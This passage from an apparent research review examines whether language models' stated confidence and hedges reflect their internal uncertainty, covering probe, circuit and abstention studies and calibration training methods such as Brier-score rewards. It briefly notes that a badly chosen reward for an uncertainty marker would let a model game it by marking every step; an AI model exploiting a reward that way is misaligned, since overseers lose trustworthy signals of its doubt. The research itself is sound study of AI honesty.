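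These experiments show only what happens when a model reads its answer back. Gemma had first produced the answers under a prompt that began with the rating instructions, and the later prompt began by mentioning a previous answer. The signal may form in the same way while a model is answering without having been asked for a rating, but the study did not test that directly.

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean and the minimum, together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. This evaluation draws on more information than the token probabilities, but stated confidence was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability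 of the answer tokens. Stated confidence also depends on the prompt, since Gemma's ratings of the same answers under the two prompts correlated at only 0.63.

Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral AI, gave similar results in the swap experiment, but overwriting its state at the line break with an average had no effect on the label. Probes showed that information about the eventual rating built up over the reasoning trace and peaked at its last token, so the model could probably retrieve it from there instead. Magistral chose "Almost certain" for about 92% of its answers, which left few low-confidence cases to study.

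### A circuit that raises the figure

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that push stated confidence too high. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers wrote a second prompt that presented the correct answer as the model's own. They measured how strongly the model favored high ratings over low ones in each prompt, and traced the difference between the two prompts to connections between the model's components.

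Most of the preference for high figures depended on a small circuit. In Qwen, removing 3,000 of about 528,000 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers. Eight of the top ten for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two sets.

Zhao and colleagues then intervened on ten components while the models rated their answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing the components' outputs with fixed averages reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018. But calibration error can also fall because a model gives almost every answer the same low rating. A gentler intervention, which subtracted half of an "overconfidence direction", left a calibration error of 0.063 but a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161), so it probably preserved more of the difference between the ratings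 of right and wrong answers. On MMLU, the best settings reduced calibration error by only 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

The researchers conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Their choice of cases favours this conclusion, because they found the circuit using only wrong answers for which substituting the true answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. In such cases, the signal does not follow correctness. The interventions are stronger evidence because they improved calibration on the full sets of questions. In the selected cases, the true answer was one the model had not chosen, so the model's confidence may partly measure how far an answer agrees with its own choice.

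### Commitment and correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this idea with a design borrowed from animal experiments. In the first phase, a model answers a question and, in a separate call, rates its confidence in the answer. Neither prompt mentions that the model will later be able to withdraw the answer. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which counts as "I don't know". Kumaran can then compare the stated confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right and whether the model stood by it.

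Four models answered questions without written reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions converted to a four-option test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. For comparison, Kumaran calculated answer-token confidence from the probabilities of the options. These probabilities were far too extreme, so Kumaran softened them with temperatures between 3.4 and 7.8, fitted on separate questions. At a temperature of 5, a 99.9% probability for one of two options becomes 80%.

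The table gives the AUROC of each measure for correctness, using the ten-label scale for stated confidence, and the share of right and wrong answers from which the model abstained:

| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Answer-token confidence | Abstained when right (%) | Abstained when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.62 | 62 | 75 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.66 | 14 | 17 |
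| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 65 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.73 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.67 | 78 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.80 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.73 | 61 | 79 |
| Qwen3-235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.71 | 18 | 41 |

Stated confidence was the weaker guide to correctness in all eight cases, and for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA it was barely better than chance. It predicted the models' decisions much better. Kumaran measures the difference as

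gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The gap for stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13, compared with a median of 0.02 for answer-token confidence. The decisions to abstain were poor judgments of correctness, as GPT-4o withdrew 65% of its right answers on SimpleQA. They also depended on the prompt, which had urged caution. Without the warning, GPT-4o's overall abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap for stated confidence remained.

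### The thresholding objection

A gap of this kind can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give a third of its answers a confidence of 0.9, a third 0.6 and a third 0.3, and commit whenever its confidence is above 0.5. Its confidence would predict commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.78, because some answers at 0.9 would be wrong and some at 0.3 would be right. The gap of 0.22 is larger than the median that Kumaran observed.

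To answer this objection, Kumaran used answer-token confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness, and removed from stated confidence whatever a straight line could predict from it:

remainder = stated confidence − (a + b · answer-token confidence)

The constants a and b come from a regression for each model and set of questions. If stated confidence were only a noisy copy of the same evidence, Kumaran argues, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. The same procedure in reverse gives the part of answer-token confidence that stated confidence does not share. The median AUROCs over the eight cases were:

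| Signal | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with answer tokens | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Answer-token confidence, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't capture helps predict whether the model will withdraw an answer, but doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is right. Stated confidence is therefore more than the evidence in the token probabilities plus unrelated noise from the wording.

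It does not rule out that the noise also affects the decision. If a model compares its confidence, errors included, with a threshold, those errors will move some answers above the threshold and others below it. The remainder would then predict abstention without predicting correctness, as in the table. The rating and the decision came from separate calls with no random sampling, so such an error would have to be a stable part of how the model assesses that answer. Mistakenly assessing the answer as correct would be one such error, since it would both raise the rating and lead the model to answer instead of abstaining.

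The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the extra component is a readiness to commit or a shared error in judging correctness. Kumaran allows that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Under either reading, an overseer who already has these models' token probabilities learns almost nothing more from their stated confidence about which answers are wrong.

### The same test after written reasoning

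Kumaran repeated the test on four reasoning models, with four sets of questions each. The models saw their reasoning traces again when they rated their answers and when they decided whether to commit. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of the 16 cases, with a median gap of 0.16.

Answer-token confidence was available in only seven cases, and it no longer had a clear advantage. The figures are AUROCs for correctness:

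| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Answer-token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HLE | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B, SuperGPQA | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Stated confidence did better in four of the seven, including all three from the hardest sets, SuperGPQA and HLE. By the end of a trace, the answer tokens often have probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer is right, as Welch and colleagues also found in their experiments. Those probabilities are then a poor measure of the model's evidence, so the remainder analysis is less informative here. The part of stated confidence that they can't explain may include real evidence from the trace. The advice to prefer token probabilities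 applies to models that answer directly, and an overseer should therefore not extend it to models that reason first.

### A decision that is predictable before the request

Kumaran trained linear probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after its answer, in a prompt that did not mention abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether the answer was right (0.66). At the end of the question, before the answer appeared, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about whether the model will abstain therefore seems to arise once it has processed its answer.

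A model's stated confidence only partly reflects even its readiness to commit to an answer. In Gemma 4, the two stated measures and answer-token confidence together predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.82. In Gemma 3, they reached only 0.65, while a probe reached 0.95.

To test for a causal link, Kumaran took the direction in Gemma 4's hidden states that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the part that lies along the corresponding direction for answer tokens. Shifting the hidden states towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already seldom abstained. Shifting them along the direction for answer tokens also changed whether the model abstained, so both kinds of information can influence that decision.

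### Does "probably" keep the same meaning?

Models express confidence more often with hedges than with numbers. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always uses the word at about the same level of internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They defined the internal confidence of a hedge as the average sampling agreement of the sentences that contain it. If "probably" occurs in three sentences with agreements of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8. They treated unhedged sentences as a separate category.

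Within one set of questions, these values were fairly stable. A hedge's value estimated on half of the data differed from the agreement of new sentences containing it by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the new sentences came from a different set of questions, this error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In all 13 models, the same hedge tended to go with higher agreement on tasks where the model was more accurate, though the link was weak for some. A reader who learned from easy questions how much confidence "probably" conveys would therefore overestimate the model's confidence on hard ones.

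In most models, the contrast between hedging and not hedging carries over to new tasks, but finer differences between hedges do not. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking from least to most confident had an average correlation of 0.88 between tasks, which fell to 0.27 without the unhedged category. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39, while for the small Qwen3-1.7B it stayed at 0.78.

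The values also varied little within each task, although the models' agreement on individual sentences ranged from 0 to 1. The models thus expressed a wide range of internal confidence with a narrow range of hedges, even though Liu and Cohan had told them to hedge when uncertain and to use at most one hedge per sentence.

### Can a sentence carry a whole distribution?

A single figure or hedge describes a model's confidence in one answer but doesn't identify the alternatives. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could describe all the answers it might have given. Suppose a model, asked the same question repeatedly, answers Canberra 60% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. A sentence giving all three cities with their percentages would convey the whole distribution, whereas "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne" would leave out the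 percentages and "It is Canberra" would also leave out the other cities.

The researchers, mostly at Apple, express this requirement with an idea from statistics called sufficiency. Let A₁ to A_N be sampled answers, S a summary and B a further answer from the same model. The summary is sufficient if

p(B | A₁, …, A_N) = p(B | S)

With an ideal summary of a model's sampled answers, a reader can predict the next answer exactly as well as someone who has read all the samples. The SelfReflect metric measures how close a summary comes to this ideal. It hides one word of a new answer and has a second language model guess it, once with 50 sampled answers in view and once with only the summary. The score is the distance between the two sets of word probabilities, averaged over many words, answers and questions, so lower is better. In a test with deliberately flawed summaries, the metric in 94% of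 cases gave a better score to a complete summary than to one that left out some possibilities and details.

Kirchhof and colleagues used it to compare several kinds of description on three sets of factual questions. A model could give its plain answer, describe its possible answers directly, describe them after reasoning about them, or summarise 20 of its own samples. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000. The first column of figures shows the share of questions on which repeated samples all gave the same answer.

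| Model | Same answer every time (%) | Plain answer | Direct description | Description after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 36 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | – | 93 | – | 96 | 85 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | – | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |

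For these models, a description written in one pass was no more faithful than the plain answer, and usually less so. Reasoning did not help, even in models trained to reason. Summaries of actual samples were better in every row. The scores have no natural scale, but on one set of questions, people's summaries of samples from Qwen2.5-72B scored 90 and the model's own summaries scored 88. The models therefore wrote good summaries when given the samples.

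A plain answer is hard to improve on because it is the ideal summary when a model always gives the same answer. When Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about its possible answers, it described several on 36% of the questions even though its samples contained only one, which is exaggeration. Its plain answer gave only one answer on 46% of the questions when the samples contained several, which is erasure. The model was evidently able to list alternatives but not to identify when its own answers varied.

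Some of the extra alternatives were useful. Descriptions written after reasoning contained the true answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for plain answers and 76.0% for summaries of samples, as graded by a language model. Some alternatives may have been true answers that the tested model would rarely give when asked directly.

### Distributions that models can describe but not sample

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a failure in the other direction. They told GPT-4o to produce one outcome per call, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, and it produced A in all 200 calls. When they asked for the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30.

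Error here is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always answering A when the target is 70/30 gives an error of 0.30. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and at least 0.43 when it had to sample, however the request was worded. Raising the sampling temperature could not fix this. On some targets, the logits of the top two tokens differed by more than 14, while a 70/30 split requires a difference of 0.85. Producing that split would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest permitted setting was 2.

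Describing a distribution is easy when the prompt has just stated it, so this part of the study mostly compares repeating a target with acting on it. In a second experiment, GPT-4o had to rely on its own knowledge. Jang and colleagues asked it how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its direct estimates had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it played 100 individual respondents and the researchers pooled their answers.

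Neither task is about the model's own uncertainty. The first distribution was in the prompt, and the model could have learned about the second from text about public opinion. But a model's distribution over its own answers to a trivia question normally isn't in any text until someone samples it. This difference explains how models can do well in one study and badly in the other. They can describe a distribution when they have learned about it from text, including a list of their own samples, but prompting alone does not get them to read it from their internal states.

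The sampling failure also complicates the comparison because a model whose answers collapse onto one option may produce less varied samples than its knowledge would support. Some of Qwen2.5-72B's "exaggerated" alternatives could be reasonable doubts that were missing from its samples. Kirchhof and colleagues measured how well the description agreed with the samples, which can't show which of the two better represents what the model knows.

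### Language, access or training

Models write adequate summaries when they have samples to work from, and a few percentages can express the distribution over short answers, so language is not the main obstacle to reporting uncertainty. Hedges are less precise, but the models in Liu and Cohan's tests did not use even a few hedges consistently across tasks.

Access to internal states is harder to assess. The swap experiment showed that a model draws on its hidden states when it rates an answer, so it has some access. But the signal at the line break forms after the answer and concerns that answer. To describe the rival answers and their shares, the model would need information from earlier positions, before it settled on an answer. Zur and colleagues used probes to find such information in a small model, but that doesn't show that the model can use it to describe the rivals.

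Training could explain why a model fails to report information available to it. Ordinary post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, affects how models handle distributions. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints, through three stages of post-training and found that its average sampling error rose from 0.24 to 0.32, then to 0.41 and 0.44. Qwen2.5's error was 0.20 originally, 0.17 after further training on material other than instructions, and 0.54 in the instruction-tuned version. These experiments measured sampling, not the accuracy of stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues suspect that post-training also strengthens the circuit behind inflated ratings, but they examined only post-trained models.

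The failed descriptions in Kirchhof and colleagues' study came from prompting alone, so they fit equally well with a model that cannot access the information and one that has never learned to report it. Training a model on summaries of its own samples could separate the two explanations. If it could then describe its answers to unfamiliar questions in one pass, better than a second model trained on the same summaries could, the information must have been available internally.

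## Can training make the words carry the uncertainty?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. It can also make the model's hedges match how often its sampled answers agree, but that is a different goal. The imagined model that absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums should learn to state low confidence in them if it is trained towards correctness, but should keep asserting them without a hedge if it is trained towards sampling agreement.

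### Rewarding the right figure

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so nothing in the reward discourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and used this reward instead:

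reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is

0.7 · (1 − q)² + 0.3 · q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

This is 0.21 for a stated 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

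With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving deliberately wrong answers at zero confidence. Adding c removes this incentive, because an answer with probability p of being right, stated at confidence p, scores p² on average. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score is also proper, but using it here would not remove the incentive, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

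Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
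|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The improvement in AUROC shows that the model did more than lower all its confidence figures. The new reward reduced accuracy very little compared with the ordinary one. Calibration transferred only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error of 0.21 is still large.

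The trained model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence figure. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. Adding such an analysis to the model trained on correctness alone reduced the error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and the written analysis may not explain the figure.

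Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from the same kind of reward in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, where they trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on mathematics. The model answered 37.6% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, with a calibration error of 0.562. All of that error was overconfidence, so its average stated confidence must have been about 94%. A model can evidently learn to state suitable confidence levels for one kind of question and still overstate its confidence on another.

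*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula multiplied out, with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On factual questions, training with this reward cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed little (34.5% to 35.8%). The share of errors stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Before training, the last layer favoured high digits for right and wrong answers alike, but afterwards many wrong answers led to low digits. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that training sharpened a signal the model already had.

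Even after training, a model's stated figures can leave out useful information. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a second full model to read each question and response and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Its AUROC exceeded that of stated figures trained with the Brier reward by 0.161 on familiar questions and 0.078 on unfamiliar ones. Damani and colleagues had found that stated figures outperformed such estimators, especially on new tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training the estimators for too long. With extended training, their estimator's Brier score on unfamiliar questions worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. Because the estimator is a separately trained network, its advantage does not measure exactly how much information the answering model has but omits from its stated figures.

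### A marker for doubtful steps

A confidence figure stated after the answer comes too late to improve that answer. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a model to write a special marker whenever a reasoning step seemed unreliable, so that a program could look up evidence before the model answered. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it.

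These rewards determine what the marker means. If using it does not change the answer, and the answer has probability p of being right, the marker pays off when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

which holds when p is below about 0.57. A reader could thus take the marker to mean "less than a 57% chance", but another choice of rewards would give it another meaning. If marked right answers also earned 5 points, the model would do best to mark everything. *UCPO*, a training method that rewards models for expressing uncertainty, tries to prevent such exploitation by adjusting the reward as the model improves and according to the difficulty of each question.

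Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. The marker seems to reflect the model's internal state to some degree, because a small probe on the hidden states around its first use could help predict whether the final answer was wrong.

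### Teaching a model its own probe's score

A model's stated confidence tends to follow its readiness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the stated figures with ones read from the model's hidden states. Using TriviaQA questions, they trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be right. The model then wrote 20 traces per question, and a program replaced every confidence figure with the probe's score, leaving the answers and all other words unchanged. A second model filtered out traces whose wording clashed with the new figure, and the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining traces.

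The probe learned from answers marked right or wrong, so this target is only partly internal. It is an estimate of correctness, limited to what a probe can read in the hidden state. To find out how much the choice of target matters, Xi and colleagues trained other versions on different labels but otherwise in the same way. They tested all of them on TriviaQA and on three other sets of factual questions:

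| Source of the confidence label | TriviaQA ECE | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share of the model's samples that are right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of samples that give the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe score for each trace | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

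Training on the share of correct samples produced a worse-calibrated model than training on the probe's estimates, even though the share is the more accurate estimate of how well the model does on a training question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the share varies in ways the hidden state does not encode, so the model can only memorise that variation question by question. A further test supports this explanation. Labels that ranked the traces by the probe but took their values from the share gave a calibration error of 0.145 on the other sets, compared with 0.233 for labels that ranked the traces by the share and took their values from the probe.

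Accuracy rose by about two percentage points, but it rose as much when the researchers left the original figures in place, so the new labels hardly affected the answers. Without the new labels, calibration error on the other sets stayed at 0.522. For a second model, Ministral-3-8B, calibration error fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with a probe score for each trace.

The method is less reliable on unfamiliar material and persistent errors. On MATH-500 mathematics problems, the TriviaQA probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were inaccurate. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers asked each question with its options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's confidence was still about 0.67, and the trained model did not detect these errors either.

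The training examples also show how a model could learn to give a better confidence figure without better reasons for it. In one trace, Qwen names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, when the right answer is Glasgow. It puts its confidence at about 85% and gives as its reason that it has heard this before. The edited trace changes the figure to 66%, which comes from the hidden state, but keeps the same reason. Xi and colleagues' method does make the figures within a response agree. Another method, ConfTuner, trains only the final figure. Among responses that also stated a confidence in the trace, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases with ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% with Xi and colleagues' method.

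### Hedges that follow sampling agreement

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model to hedge without using information about which answers are right. The model answers each training question ten times, and the confidence in each answer is the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. A fixed table, based on how people interpret hedging words, converts this share into a hedge, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90. Another language model works the hedge into the answer, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the results.

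The researchers trained OLMo2 13B on questions from PopQA. The model's faithfulness, averaged over ten levels of confidence, rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty gave 0.58. On two other sets of factual questions, the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and the distribution of answers across repeated runs stayed close to the untrained model's.

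The trained model's score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 it would get by wording every answer as a half-sure guess, but it varied its wording. It used "impossible" for 34% of PopQA answers, "almost impossible" for 20% and "certain" for 2%. A version that predicted a number instead of a hedge scored higher, at 0.81, although fewer than 1% of its figures were above 0.7. Part of that score may come from keeping its figures near the middle of the scale.

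Some of the hedges would also mislead an ordinary reader. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model in one run called it "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. The hedge correctly reflects that few other runs named him, but a reader will probably take it as a confident denial rather than a weak guess. A name followed by "but this is only a guess" would convey the low agreement between runs more clearly.

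Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, criticise such fixed sentence patterns as repetitive and hard to generalise. They train the confidence figures and the wording separately. They first use reinforcement learning to reward a model for giving each sentence a confidence close to its sampling agreement. They also reward correctness and calibration, because rewarding faithfulness alone can make both worse. A second language model then rewrites the response, replacing the figures with hedges suited to the reader.

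The training has an additional signal. The model predicts how faithful its own figures are, and accurate predictions strengthen the reward for responses that are more faithful than average. The multiplier is

1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − measured faithfulness)²

If three of four sentences have a faithful figure and the model predicts 0.55, Z is 1 − (0.55 − 0.75)² = 0.96, so the faithfulness part of the learning signal is multiplied by 1.96. Liu and colleagues report that this improves results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning while preserving accuracy, and that the gains carry over from one training dataset to a range of other tasks. Because another model writes the hedges, though, their result shows that a model can learn to report faithful figures but is weaker evidence that it can learn to hedge well itself.

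### A failed attempt on a small model

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a similar experiment, including the conditions for abandoning it. Gemma 3 4B, the model used, stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers. Cacioli had it answer 2,000 training questions ten times each and converted the number of right answers to each question into a confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Although the title refers to self-consistency, the labels measure correctness, since computing them requires knowing the right answers.

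The plan also limited training to questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. That filter left 1,107 questions, nearly all with labels close to 95%. The model could fit these examples by always stating high confidence, and it learned to do so. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed under the registered rules.

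Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same labels in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the match between labels and questions, not from practice with the format. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Answers it gave 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time, and answers it gave 95% were right 77.1% of the time, a calibration error of about 0.18. The labels probably caused these extreme values, since the model had got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong.

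The rescue is weaker evidence than the registered result because Cacioli chose the change after seeing why the first attempt had failed, and has not repeated the experiment on another model. The training also changed the answers, and accuracy was again well below the original, at 49.7%. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy there rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the training had changed the format of the responses, and the scoring program could not read most of the control model's responses. The clearest lesson is that a model cannot learn when to express doubt from training examples that contain almost none.

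### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers, with a separate target for each. If the model answers a question correctly in six of eight attempts, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in all eight. The target for the second is 1 in the six correct attempts and 0 in the other two.

For the first figure, using the group's success rate as the target mainly reduces noise. Single outcomes would give the same best value, 0.75, because the model cannot know before reasoning whether the attempt will succeed. The success rate is a worse target for the second figure, because it would train the model to state 0.75 even when the trace contains a visible mistake.

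On a set of mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error 52.5% lower than the best method that gives only one figure, and its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the highest. It also had the lowest calibration error on GPQA and TriviaQA, which were outside its training. Matching each figure to its target helped most on such unfamiliar questions. It is easiest to judge whether the second figure responds to the trace by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question, since the first figure should not differ between them.

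Xi and colleagues' best result does not fit this principle. It came from giving every trace for a question the same average label, even though the model states its confidence after answering. One reason may be that their probe barely separated right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.650. When a model tries to recall a fact, its trace may contain little evidence about whether the recollection is true, whereas a mathematics trace contains steps that the model can check.

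### Doubt within the trace

Wang and colleagues train confidence at several points along a trace. They cut the trace at set lengths, make the model answer at once four times, and record the share of right answers. A probe estimates the same share from the hidden state at the cut. The model then earns a bonus for the difference

margin = average probe confidence where at least half are right − average probe confidence elsewhere

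Suppose that at four cuts the forced answers are right 0%, 25%, 75% and 100% of the time, and the probe gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The probe averages 0.75 on the two more accurate cuts and 0.35 on the other two, so the margin is 0.40. The bonus is added to the main reward for the final answer with a weight of 0.1. It does not update the probe, so the model can increase the bonus only by writing traces whose hidden states make good and bad stretches easier to tell apart.

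This training raised accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 54.3% to 61.8%, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1%). It reduced calibration error from 0.101 to 0.091, while ordinary training increased it to 0.130. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, which were outside the training, the error was 0.051, compared with 0.130 after ordinary training. Part of the advantage may come from the probe, which Wang and colleagues trained alongside the model throughout. They trained the probes for the other two models afterwards, on traces from only 80 problems.

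All these figures describe the probe's confidence, which does not appear in the model's text. In traces on AIME 2025 problems, self-correction, hedging and admitted gaps in knowledge appeared about as often as in the original model's traces, while ordinary reinforcement learning sharply reduced self-correction. The better calibration therefore did not depend on more written doubt, and someone who read only the traces would not see the improvement.

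*It's All Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach and puts markers of doubt into the text that models learn from at the very start. The researchers, from the company PleIAs and several European universities, trained models on artificial text derived from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The reasoning traces in this text use symbols for "certain" and "uncertain". To test the symbols, the researchers asked each model what it knew about 500 topics from those articles, and had another model check every claim against the article. The table gives the average share of claims that the article supported:

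| Model size (parameters) | Mostly "certain" symbols | Mostly "uncertain" symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, 1 billion active | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the three larger models, the symbols predicted how accurate the response would be, though the differences were modest. The largest model also declined to answer on 67% of topics outside its training articles, compared with 20% of those inside. But when it did attempt an unfamiliar topic, 62% of its checkable claims were true, down from 82%.

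The symbols probably didn't start out as reports of internal confidence. Another model wrote the training traces with the source passage in view, so its symbols could not reflect what the new models would later know. The larger models may have learned which topics tend to attract uncertainty, or they may have connected the symbols to their own knowledge during training. Comparing the symbols with hidden states or sampling agreement could separate these explanations. The smallest model learned only to make fewer claims when its trace was full of "uncertain" symbols, an average of 10.6 instead of 11.7. Those claims were just as likely to be true as the ones it had marked as certain.

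## What can an overseer learn from words, and what from internal states?

Most overseers cannot retrain the models they rely on, so what they learn about a model's doubt depends on how much of its output and internal state they can see. To detect erasure or exaggeration in a single answer, an overseer needs some view of the model's internal confidence:
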